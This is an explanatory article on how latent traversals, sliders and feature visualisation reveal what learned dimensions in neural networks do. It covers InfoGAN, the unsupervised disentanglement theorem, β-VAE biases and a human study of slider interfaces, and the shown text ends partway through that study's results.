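# Latent traversals, sliders and feature visualisation as ways to show what a learned dimension does

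## What a learned dimension is and how it can be displayed

Latent traversals, sliders and feature visualisation are methods for finding out what a single number inside a neural network stands for. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs are good enough. In the process, the network comes to represent its material with its own set of numbers, which can range from a handful to thousands. These numbers have no labels, and one may follow the width of a face while another follows a blend of lighting and age that has no name. Researchers mostly work out what a number stands for by looking at examples. They change the number and watch the output, or they search for the inputs that drive the number to an extreme.

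### Generators and encoders

A generator is a model that turns a short list of numbers into an example, such as an image. The numbers in the short list are "latent" because they do not appear in the example itself. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, write the generator as g(z), where z is the short list and x = g(z) is the example. One of the generators in their experiments makes a good first specimen, because they wrote it by hand and nothing in it is hidden. It turns five numbers into a curve of 64 points:

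x_t = z_1·t + z_2 + z_3·sin(z_4·t + z_5)

This formula describes a straight line with a wave added to it. z_1 sets the slope of the line and z_2 its height, while z_3 sets how tall the wave is, z_4 its frequency and z_5 where it begins. A trained generator of faces does the same kind of job, but with so much more arithmetic that reading its formula doesn't help us understand what each number does.

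An encoder runs the other way, from an example to latent numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes an encoder E that reduces a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels (154,587 numbers, at three per pixel) to 4,096 numbers. A generator G learned to reconstruct the photograph from those numbers, so that G(E(x)) ≈ x.

Their encoder is the front part of an image classifier, a network that takes in a photograph and outputs a probability for each of a thousand labels. The classifier computes many intermediate numbers on the way to these probabilities, although it generates no images. The parts of the network that produce the intermediate numbers are called units. A unit is either a single neuron or a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same test at every position in the image. The number that unit i outputs for an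 input x is its activation, a_i(x).

A latent dimension, or latent coordinate, is one of these learned numbers, in a generator or any other network. The term also covers a direction in the space of these numbers. Moving along a direction changes several numbers at once in fixed proportions, for example raising one by two units for every unit another is lowered. Directions matter because networks often spread what a person would call one property over many coordinates.

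### Traversals and sliders

To make a latent traversal, a researcher picks a starting list b, replaces one entry with a series of evenly spaced values, and runs the generator on each version:

g(z) with z_i = v, and z_j = b_j for every other j, for v = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2

The result is a row of five pictures that differ only through z_i. If the face grows wider from left to right and nothing else changes, the viewer concludes that z_i is width. The 2016 paper on InfoGAN, an image generator, used rows like this for handwritten digits, and the format is still in use. Evenly spaced values of v don't always change the pictures evenly. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) includes traversals of models with only two latent dimensions. Most of the changes are smooth, but in a model of gerbil calls, one row barely changes until it crosses what looks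 like a boundary between two kinds of call, where the output changes abruptly.

A slider is an interactive control for the same operation. As the viewer drags it, the latent number changes and the output updates immediately. The main advantage is that the viewer can combine settings of several sliders. With five dimensions and seven settings each, a full sheet of traversals has 35 pictures, but the settings combine in 16,807 ways. Ross and colleagues defend sliders on this ground, drawing on the idea from research on learning that interacting parts are harder to understand when a teacher explains them one at a time.

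Sliders need software, which is one reason published papers show them less often than rows of pictures. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reject the obvious design of one slider per latent dimension, because a face generator such as StyleGAN2 has 512 dimensions or more and nobody can adjust that many by hand. A designer who wants a usable panel has to choose a few directions first, and that choice determines much of what the viewer can discover.

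### Exemplars and feature visualisation

In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at bars of light in particular positions and orientations. The same approach works on an artificial unit. A researcher runs the unit over a large collection of photographs and keeps those with the highest activations, commonly the top nine. These photographs are exemplars, which are examples, found or made, that have a very high or very low value on a dimension.

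A traversal changes one coordinate and holds the rest fixed, whereas found exemplars vary in every coordinate, so the viewer has to guess what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The viewer cannot tell from that photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack a picture that would answer the question.

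Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a way of making exemplars instead of finding them. The researcher looks for

x* = arg max a_i(x)

which is the input x, out of all possible inputs, that makes the activation of unit i as large as possible. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the input that makes it as small as possible. In practice a program usually starts from random noise and alters the pixels little by little so that the activation climbs. *SALVE*, a 2025 work on editing networks through their latent features, applies the technique to features that a second network had extracted from the first one's activations, so the method has long since outgrown single neurons.

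*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, argues for generating images by optimisation even when real ones are available. Real photographs include whatever tends to appear alongside the thing that drives the unit, such as branches with birds, whereas nothing in optimisation favours adding these accompaniments unless they raise the activation. The article acknowledges that optimisation generally yields one extremely positive example and, with some ingenuity, a very negative one, while a collection of real images shows the whole range, including those that activate the unit only moderately.

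### What a dimension causes and what it responds to

A traversal shows how a dimension affects the output, while feature visualisation shows what input a unit responds to. These are different properties, and some dimensions have only one of them. The latent numbers fed into a generator come from a random draw or a user's slider, so they don't respond to any input. A classifier's final outputs do respond to input, but there are no later layers for them to influence. A unit in the middle of a network has both properties, and what it responds to can differ from what it causes in the output.

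The clearest demonstration needs only two sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a brain signal s and a nuisance d, such as the heartbeat. The first sensor picks up both and the second picks up the nuisance alone:

x_1 = s + d and x_2 = d

If we treat this pair of equations as a generator and traverse s, the first sensor rises in step with s and the second stays constant. The best unit for detecting s from the sensors computes x_1 − x_2, because the subtraction removes the heartbeat exactly. This unit gives the two sensors equal weights with opposite signs. Feature visualisation of the unit, restricted to inputs of a fixed overall size, therefore produces an input with the first sensor high and the second equally far below zero. A viewer who took this input for a picture of the signal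 would conclude that s pushes the second sensor down, when s has no effect on it.

The detector is working as it should. It has to pick up its target and cancel whatever might be mistaken for it, so its weights mix the two jobs. Haufe and colleagues, writing for neuroscientists, point out what could happen if a surgeon used such weights as a map of where to cut. For linear models, they correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the sensors vary together. If s and d are independent, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly describes what s does. They say nonlinear models have the same problem, but they derive the correction only for linear ones. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to directions that stand for concepts in neural networks. In simulated activations where the true direction was known,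 a direction fitted to separate examples with the concept from examples without it strayed from the true one, while a direction computed by a method like Haufe's correction recovered it.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Its learned units responded much like cells in the visual cortex that biologists had taken for detectors of edges or bars, although the network was computing curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that establishing a cell's function requires knowing both its inputs and its outgoing connections, which they named its "projective field".

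More recent examples come from language models. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is most active on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Neither the sentences nor the words describe the feature well alone, but together they suggest something like "trade war" or "bidding war". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave input and output scores to 100 randomly chosen features in each layer of two models. The input score measures how well a feature's characteristic words match the words that activate it, and the output score measures how far amplifying the feature promotes those words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the layers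 tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that some features describe the input, others describe the coming output, and others are intermediate quantities in the computation, possibly all within one layer. This explanation does not require every dimension to have two unrelated meanings. A display of preferred inputs suits features that describe the input. For other features, the display can be accurate and still mislead readers about what the feature is for.

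### The baseline case

A dimension such as "wider" can only be shown on a concrete example. To see what it does to a face, a viewer needs a particular face, with its own age, expression and head tilt, and sees that face become wider. The baseline case is this concrete example, whose other properties stay fixed. The term also covers the ordinary example that a viewer compares with a high or low exemplar, since a high exemplar is hard to interpret without seeing an ordinary one.

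If a generator were linear, the choice of baseline example would not matter, because one step along z_i would add the same thing to every example. Real generators are not linear, and neither is the hand-written one with the line and the wave. Suppose we traverse z_4, the tightness of the ripples, starting from a curve whose wave height z_3 is zero. Every picture in the row is the same straight line, and the viewer concludes that z_4 does nothing. The effect of z_4 is obvious when the starting curve has a tall wave. With the distribution that Ross and colleagues used for wave height, roughly one curve in ten has a height below 0.1, so nearly flat starting curves are not rare.

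Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, build the baseline case into the controls of an image-editing tool. The user chooses a starting point z_0, then a direction, which the tool computes as the difference between an example that has the wanted property and one that lacks it, and finally sets the step size α with a slider:

z_new = z_0 + α(z_pos − z_neg)

They treat this sum as a fast approximation and warn that a direction with a clear meaning near one starting point may lose that meaning elsewhere.

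A display of a learned dimension is hard to judge without knowing what the researchers varied (a single coordinate, a direction through many, or the pixels of an input), which baseline they started from, and whether they tried more than one. Readers also need to know how anyone checked the viewer's interpretation. A viewer who sees a row of widening faces and says "width" is guessing, and "weight" or "age" may fit nearly as well. One way to test the guess is to ask the viewer to predict how the next step will change a face they have not seen, and then run the generator.

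## InfoGAN's digits, faces and chairs

In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) tried to train an image generator, without labels, in which a few latent dimensions would each control something a person could name. They added one term to the training objective of an existing kind of generator. The resulting rows of pictures are easy to read, but two years later other researchers proved that a method trained only on images cannot guarantee one property per dimension unless something in the model or the data favours the right axes.

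### The adversarial game and the latent code

The existing generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which the generator G, fed with random numbers z, trains against a second network called the discriminator, D. The discriminator takes in an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. A single quantity measures how well the discriminator is doing:

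V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images in the left-hand term and over random draws of z in the right-hand one. V is high when D gives real images probabilities near 1 and generated images near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs P_data(x) / (P_data(x) + P_G(x)), where P_data(x) and P_G(x) are how common the image x is among real and generated images. If the two distributions match, this fraction is ½ for every image, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

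V depends only on the images that come out, so its value can be the same whether the third number in z controls slant or slant depends on all the numbers at once in some tangled way. Chen and colleagues therefore split the generator's input in two. One part, still called z, is plain noise that they don't try to interpret. The other is a short latent code c, and the generator becomes G(z, c).

The split alone achieves nothing, because a generator can ignore c and produce the same range of images whatever its value. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues add a term for mutual information, which measures how much an image reveals about the code that went into it:

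I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x), where x = G(z, c)

H(c) is the entropy of the code, a measure of how uncertain we are about its value before seeing the image. H(c|x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the image does not depend on the code, the two are equal and I is zero. The full objective is V(D, G) − λI(c; G(z, c)), which the generator is trained to minimise. The constant λ sets how much the information term counts.

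### A lower bound that a program can compute

Computing I directly would require P(c|x), the true probability of each code given an image, and nobody has a formula for that. Chen and colleagues get round this with a second distribution Q(c|x), which is a network's guess at the code. The derivation begins by writing out the remaining uncertainty:

I(c; x) = H(c) + E_x E_c'[log P(c'|x)], with c' drawn from P(c|x)

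For any Q at all, log P(c'|x) equals log Q(c'|x) plus log(P(c'|x)/Q(c'|x)). Averaged over c', the last piece is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. Dropping it can therefore only make the total smaller:

I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E_x E_c'[log Q(c'|x)]

One difficulty remains, since c' still has to come from the unknown P(c|x). But suppose we draw a code c, generate an image x from it, and then draw a fresh code c' from P(c|x). The pair (c', x) has exactly the same joint distribution as the pair (c, x). We can skip the fresh draw and use the code we started with:

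L_I(G, Q) = E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c), with c drawn from its prior and x = G(z, c)

During training, the program picks a code, such as category 7, uses G to generate an image from it, and passes the image to Q. It then adjusts both Q and G to raise the probability that Q assigns to category 7. In most of the experiments, Q shares nearly all its layers with the discriminator, so it adds very little computation.

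For a ten-way code with equal probabilities, H(c) = −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.30. The other term in L_I, E[log Q(c|x)], is the average logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero. L_I is therefore at most ln 10, and reaches it when Q always gives the right category probability 1. L_I would be about 2.20 if Q always gave the right category probability 0.9, and 0 if Q always gave every category probability 0.1. At its maximum, L_I equals the mutual information, because the mutual information can't exceed H(c) either.

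In the experiment, L_I rose quickly to about 2.30. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN alongside a Q network, without rewarding the generator for informative codes, and found little mutual information. They add that another architecture might give a higher value, though they had not seen this happen.

Reaching 2.30 means that Q can recover the category from the image, but not that the categories are digits. A generator that used the ten values for ten degrees of slant, or ten pen thicknesses, would score just as well, provided Q could distinguish them. Chen and colleagues therefore had to look at images to find out what the code represented.

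### The digits

The pictures come from a model trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its generator takes one ten-way categorical code c_1, two continuous codes c_2 and c_3 drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. Chen and colleagues chose this layout, reasoning that a digit has one of ten identities and also varies continuously in angle and stroke thickness. They trained the model without labels, but the ten-way code gave it the number of digit classes in advance.

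The displays are latent traversals. Each row starts from a different random draw of the other codes and the noise, so each column applies the same change to several baseline cases. Changing c_1 mostly switches from one digit to another, and the five samples in a column are mostly the same digit. The authors put the columns in numerical order for the figure because the categories have no inherent order. Moving c_2 turns the digits from left-leaning to right-leaning, and moving c_3 changes their width. In the same display for the ordinary GAN, the changes have no clear meaning.

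The categorical code can also be checked without relying on visual judgement. If we match each category to a digit, c_1 classifies MNIST digits with a 5% error rate. The matching requires labels, but the training used none. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it measures how closely the categories agree with the labels people give the digits. The paper has no comparable figure for c_2 and c_3, whose interpretations as "rotation" and "width" rest on the rows of images alone. Ross and colleagues later measured how well people could use such dimensions.

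Chen and colleagues found it remarkable that when the generator stretches or rotates a digit, it also adjusts details such as the thickness and style of the strokes so that the result still looks natural. This improves the pictures but makes the dimension harder to label. If a dimension changes width along with whatever accompanies width in real handwriting, the label "width" is slightly inaccurate.

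InfoGAN also plots the continuous codes from −2 to 2, although training used only values from −1 to 1. The digits continue to lean and widen recognisably in the half of that range outside the training values, and the paper presents this as a test of whether the representation generalises. The wider range also makes the change from one end of a row to the other larger than any the model produced in training, so the codes' effects look more pronounced than they would over the trained range.

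*InfoGAN and beyond*, a student replication at Cambridge by Calvo Ordoñez, Nikolić and Ujváry, gives a rough idea of how repeatable these results are. As in the original, L_I rose to 2.3 and the categorical code captured digit identity. Their continuous codes controlled thickness and tilt, where the original's controlled rotation and width. Tilt is presumably the original's rotation, but thickness and width are different properties. When they switched to a Wasserstein GAN, the categorical code still worked tolerably, but the continuous codes became hard to interpret, and they captioned one such row with a question mark in place of a meaning. Their attempt to repeat the original's experiment on celebrity photographs did not produce the expected results.

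### Faces, chairs and the best of five runs

Chen and colleagues then turned to computer-rendered faces and chairs, where they could compare InfoGAN with an earlier model, DC-IGN. DC-IGN had learned dimensions for pose and lighting from images grouped in advance so that the members of a group differed in only one respect. InfoGAN had no such groups. With five continuous codes, it produced rows in which a face turns from side to side (azimuth), tips up or down (elevation), is lit differently, or goes from wide to narrow. The change in width looks like a discovery, because nobody had labelled the width of the faces. On the chairs, one row shows a chair rotating and another shows chairs of different widths.

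For each factor, both figures show the representation "that most resembles prior supervised results" out of five random runs, according to their captions.

A random run here means training the network again from a different starting point. If only one run in five gives a clean azimuth row, the chance of getting at least one in five runs is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If only one run in ten does, five runs would still produce a row to print 41% of the time. The printed row could therefore come from a method that usually succeeds or one that usually fails, and the paper does not report how the other four runs looked.

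The selection also changes what "without supervision" means. The training used no labels, but the person choosing among the five runs knew what azimuth looks like and was looking for it. People with unfamiliar datasets would want such a method most, but they have no earlier supervised result to compare with. Chen and colleagues had none for the width of the faces either, since they say the earlier work never labelled it, and it isn't clear how they applied the rule to that row.

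The appendix shows that the choice went beyond the starting point. For the faces, azimuth, elevation and lighting each had their own learning rates, and azimuth also had a different λ. The width row came from the network used for lighting. The chairs are a starker case, because the chair model has only one continuous code. That code's information term had a weight of 10 for the rotation row and 0.05 for the width row. So the two rows come from two models, and neither has separate sliders for rotation and width.

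Chen and colleagues disclosed the selection and said it was meant to allow a direct comparison with DC-IGN, so the figures are not dishonest. They still show that a network trained without labels can have a dimension that turns a face. For the chairs, Chen and colleagues add that the "learned pose mapping varies across different types". The same code value can therefore leave two types of chair facing in different directions, and a viewer who had learned the slider's angles on an armchair could not assume that they apply to an office chair.

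### Why the objective leaves the axes free

Suppose now that the runs had all come out well. Would the InfoGAN objective be the reason? Take a generator with two latent codes, z_1 for width and z_2 for tilt, which are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). In this example z_1 and z_2 are codes that we want to interpret, not noise. Turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new codes:

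u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and u_2 = (z_2 − z_1)/√2

We can undo the turn with z_1 = (u_1 − u_2)/√2 and z_2 = (u_1 + u_2)/√2. Now build a second generator that takes u_1 and u_2, converts them back into width and tilt, and passes them to the first generator. Here is what a traversal of u_1 does in the second generator, with u_2 held at 0:

| u_1 | Width z_1 | Tilt z_2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
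| −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The digit grows wider and leans further at the same time. A traversal of u_2 mixes width and lean just as much, with the digit leaning further as it narrows. Both rows are smooth, and a viewer might well find a name for each.

The training objective has the same value for both generators. The joint density of z_1 and z_2 depends only on z_1² + z_2², which equals u_1² + u_2², so u_1 and u_2 are also independent standard Gaussians. Given random draws from the same prior, the second generator therefore produces the same images in the same proportions as the first. The discriminator receives only images, so V is the same.

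The mutual information is the same too. Let u = h(z) be any smooth relabelling that we can undo, with J the matrix of its partial derivatives. Changing variables shifts the entropy of the codes by a fixed amount, and shifts the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image by the same amount:

H(u) = H(z) + E[ln |det J|]

H(u|x) = H(z|x) + E[ln |det J|]

The extra terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves I(u; x) = I(z; x). For a rotation they are already zero, since det J = 1. If z and u can each be computed from the other, an image gives exactly as much information about one as about the other. The added term in InfoGAN therefore makes the generator use its codes, but its value is the same whether width and tilt are on separate sliders or mixed across both.

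InfoGAN's continuous codes were uniform, so a pair of them fills a square, and rotating a square by 45 degrees changes it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that uniform codes can still be entangled without changing their distribution. Their theorem covers any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z but is completely entangled with it, meaning that every entry of f(z) changes with every entry of z almost everywhere.

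The proof builds f by replacing each latent number with its percentile, which gives uniform variables, and converting these to standard Gaussians. It then multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix (similar to a rotation) with no zero entries and reverses the first two steps. For example, if width and tilt are uniform codes between −1 and 1 and the matrix rotates by 45 degrees, moving one new code from −0.9 to 0.9 with the other at 0 moves both width and tilt from about −0.76 to 0.76.

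Every generator with perfectly separate factors therefore has entangled counterparts that produce identical data. Whatever representation a method learns from the data alone must be entangled with respect to at least one of these generators. Locatello and colleagues say that readers familiar with causal inference may find this unsurprising. They also note that the theorem rules out success for arbitrary generators, but leaves open that real data have some structure a suitably biased method could exploit.

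### Twelve thousand trained models

To see how far existing methods depended on luck, Locatello and colleagues ran a very large experiment. It didn't include InfoGAN. By then most work on disentanglement used variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together. For each image the VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for every latent dimension j. The program draws a random number from each of these distributions, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the draws. Training minimises

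reconstruction error + β · ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − ln σ_j² − 1)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a standard Gaussian prior. A dimension adds nothing to it if μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every image, but such a dimension is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. Any information that a dimension carries adds a penalty to the loss. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE, a method from 2017, increases the penalty by setting β higher. The hope is that a network with limited capacity will use each dimension for whichever factor most reduces the reconstruction error.

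Locatello and colleagues trained the β-VAE and five related methods on seven datasets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and toy cars, where the true factors behind each image were known. They used six regularisation strengths for each method (set by β in the β-VAE) and 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

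The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with the reverse.

This would matter less if one could train fifty models and keep the best, but all six scores require the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for a substitute among quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found no consistent relationship with the scores. They also tried choosing the settings on one dataset and using them on another. The transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials under the same scoring measure, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

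Locatello and colleagues argue that showing a good score for some setting and seed proves that a good model exists but doesn't help a practitioner find it. InfoGAN's faces and chairs have the same weakness, because they show the best of five runs. The researchers acknowledge that their own experiment is limited by its toy-like images.

### Where useful axes come from

β-VAEs learn readable axes far more often than chance would allow. One common score is the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each true factor, it is the difference in information between the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about that factor, divided by the factor's entropy. A score of 1 means that each factor has a dimension to itself. On Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered coloured objects, a β-VAE averages 0.60, compared with 0.06 for a plain autoencoder, whose axes point in arbitrary directions.

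Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a shortcut in the VAE's design. They proved that rotation doesn't change the objective VAEs are supposed to optimise, just as in the width-and-tilt example. But in practice programmers let the encoder give each dimension independent noise, because that is easier to compute. This noise lies along the axes, so the direction of the axes matters.

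Suppose that one unit of width changes the picture by 3, one unit of tilt changes it by 1, and the two changes are at right angles in the space of pixels. Noise with variances a and b on the two sliders then causes an average squared reconstruction error of 9a + b. When the noise is small, the information penalty in effect fixes the product ab, say at 1. The smallest possible error is then 6, with a = 1/3 and b = 3, so the encoder is more precise about width than about tilt. If the sliders are turned by 45 degrees, each changes the picture by √5, the error becomes 5a + 5b, and its smallest value is 10. Separate sliders give a smaller error because they let the encoder be more precise about width, which changes the picture more.

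Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that the noise pushes the decoder towards latent dimensions whose effects on the output are perpendicular to one another around each point. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation in data. The paper's title includes "by accident" because nobody designed VAEs to do this.

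By the same calculation, separate sliders would have no advantage if width and tilt changed the picture by the same amount, because the smallest error would be 2 both before and after the turn. Hristov's blog post *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment* describes something similar. He trained a β-VAE on pictures of an ellipse that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position, which presumably have rather similar effects on the pixels. In ten runs with β = 1, the model kept the square of possible positions intact but often rotated it in the latent space. Sweeping one latent dimension from −2 to 2 then moved the ellipse diagonally. This made the model look entangled, although traversals along the rotated directions separated the two positions cleanly. Raising β to 10 aligned the axes more consistently, as did training for longer in a second version with varying colours.

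InfoGAN may benefit from a similar shortcut, because its Q network also treats the continuous codes as independent given the image. If width is easier to read off a digit than tilt is, the uncertainty about two codes that each mix width and tilt will be correlated. Q will fit that uncertainty badly, and L_I, the bound that InfoGAN maximises, will drop below the true mutual information. The bound can therefore be higher for separate sliders than for mixed ones, even when the mutual information is the same. This is an inference from the formulas, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

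This kind of bias is useful only if it favours the directions people care about. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) suspected that the standard datasets were helping VAEs score well. They trained a network to make small changes to every image so that an entangled set of axes would be easier to decode than a disentangled one, while leaving the true factors behind each image unchanged. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.60 to 0.09 on the altered Shapes3D images, and from 0.23 to 0.07 on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes.

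Random noise of the same size did not lower the Shapes3D score, which stayed at 0.66, so the damage there came from the structure of the changes. On dSprites, noise alone brought the score down to 0.14, which makes the damage harder to attribute to structure. A non-VAE method that relies on the time order of images scored about the same before and after the changes. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data have the helpful structure.

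### When latent factors can be recovered

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues places no restrictions on the generator. Theorists have recently studied which restrictions would make its factors identifiable, meaning that any two models that fit the data must have the same latent dimensions, apart from their order and the scale along each one. The numbers on a slider might then be unevenly spaced, but the slider would still control one factor.

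Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define a factor as something that changes the output, at every point, in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by every other factor. The VAE produces this perpendicularity by accident. They prove that, under this definition and some technical conditions on smoothness, independent factors are identifiable as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. The width-and-tilt example above has two Gaussian factors, so the result doesn't guarantee that they are identifiable.

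Their second result drops independence, which few real properties satisfy, and assumes instead that every combination of values is possible. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. They illustrate the need for this condition with the position of a ball on a pitch. Distance and angle from the centre have perpendicular effects, as the usual two coordinates do, so perpendicularity alone can't distinguish the two pairs. On a rectangular pitch, however, the ball's maximum distance from the centre depends on the angle, so some combinations of distance and angle never occur.

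Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 720 normalizing flows, which are models built from reversible steps. The models all fitted the data about equally well. Those without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects consistently failed to recover the true factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. But the data were synthetic, and their generators were built to have perpendicular effects. A separate experiment is more informative about images. It used a β-VAE with a more flexible encoder that could correlate its noise across dimensions, and kept the rest of the training the same. The MIG score fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D and from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites, which supports Rolínek and colleagues' explanation.

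Simon and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that disentanglement without labels is impossible. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Locatello and colleagues had said that success needs assumptions about the model and the data, which researchers should state, and perpendicular effects are such an assumption. Simon and colleagues say that enforcing it at the scale of large image generators remains an unsolved problem.

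Perpendicular effects are also only one candidate condition. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, study a family of conditions on how factors act on the output, none of which depends on how the factors are distributed. The strictest requires that no two factors affect the same pixel. A looser one allows overlap, as with shadows and partly hidden objects, as long as neither factor's pixels all lie within the other's, but it needs further assumptions to compensate. They also list the other approaches researchers have tried, which use extra information such as the order of video frames, several views of the same scene, or deliberate interventions.

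Conditions that require each dimension to change separate pixels suit scenes with several objects better than handwriting. A digit's width and tilt both move the edges of the same strokes, so they fail the strictest condition. One would have to measure whether their effects are even roughly perpendicular, and the answer could differ between a 1 and an 8.

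## A test of traversals, exemplars and sliders on people

Disentanglement scores such as MIG are computed without human participants, so a high score doesn't mean that someone looking at a traversal would work out what the dimension does. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had compared such scores with human understanding. They ran experiments with about 200 people, most of them workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

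There is no agreed measure of understanding to check a new one against, so Ross and colleagues used some models whose dimensions were clear by design and others whose dimensions were badly muddled. If people do equally well with both kinds, their performance can't be measuring how well they understand the dimensions.

### Models with a known answer

The dSprites images are 64 pixels square and show a single white shape on black. They vary in shape, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. Ross and colleagues made a second dataset, Sinelines, with their hand-written generator, which adds a straight line to a sine wave, x_t = z_1·t + z_2 + z_3·sin(z_4·t + z_5).

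The slope z_1 is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the height z_2 follows a standard Gaussian. The wave's height z_3 and frequency z_4 each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives many small values and a few large ones. The phase z_5, the point in its cycle where the wave begins, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2π.

For each dataset they compared three generators with five latent dimensions each. The "ground truth" generator has one dimension per true factor. For Sinelines it is the formula, and for dSprites it is a decoder trained to draw each image from its true factors. The second is a plain autoencoder, which is a VAE without the noise and the information penalty, so nothing encourages a tidy arrangement of its latent numbers. The third is a VAE, which they expected to fall between the other two.

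### Guessing from pictures and moving sliders

In the static task, participants looked at an image and said whether its value on one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. "Low" meant between the 1st and 5th percentiles of that dimension's values, "medium" between the 48th and 52nd, and "high" between the 95th and 99th. Some participants saw latent traversals in five rows, each starting from a different random example and running through seven values. Others saw exemplars in low, medium and high groups of eight. Participants could press a button to see more examples, and were told the correct answer after each guess. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

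The other task, interactive reconstruction, used sliders. The program drew two random lists of latent numbers, z and z', and displayed the images g(z) and g(z'). The participant had a control for each entry of z and tried to turn the first image into the second. A percentage on the screen showed how well the two images agreed, and the question ended when it reached 90%. For Sinelines, the two curves had to lie within 0.5 of each other at at least 58 of the 64 points. For dSprites, two shapes of equal size had to overlap across at least 90% of their area. Participants could skip a question after 30 seconds of active effort.

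Each of the six combinations of dataset and display (traversals, exemplars or sliders) had 15 participants. All 90 worked with all three models, in random order. Those with sliders attempted five targets per model, and those in the static task answered ten questions per model.

In the static task, Ross and colleagues excluded people who got the practice questions wrong. The practice images were circles that varied only in radius and colouring, yet they excluded 29% of the recruits for traversals, compared with 9% for exemplars. Some of these people may have been careless, but the gap suggests that traversals take more getting used to.

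They ran 435 statistical tests over the whole project. About 22 would fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance alone, so they divided 0.05 by 435 and required p to be below 0.00011.

### Sliders separated the models and static pictures did not

| Dataset | Model | MIG | Targets reproduced with sliders | Correct answers from exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
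| dSprites | VAE | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

With sliders, participants reproduced two to five times as many targets on the ground-truth models as on the autoencoders, and the difference passed the strict threshold on both datasets. The VAEs scored between the other two models, as expected, but their differences from them had p-values between 0.0009 and 0.006 and did not pass the threshold. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the dSprites autoencoder 6.9 and the ground-truth model 4.2.

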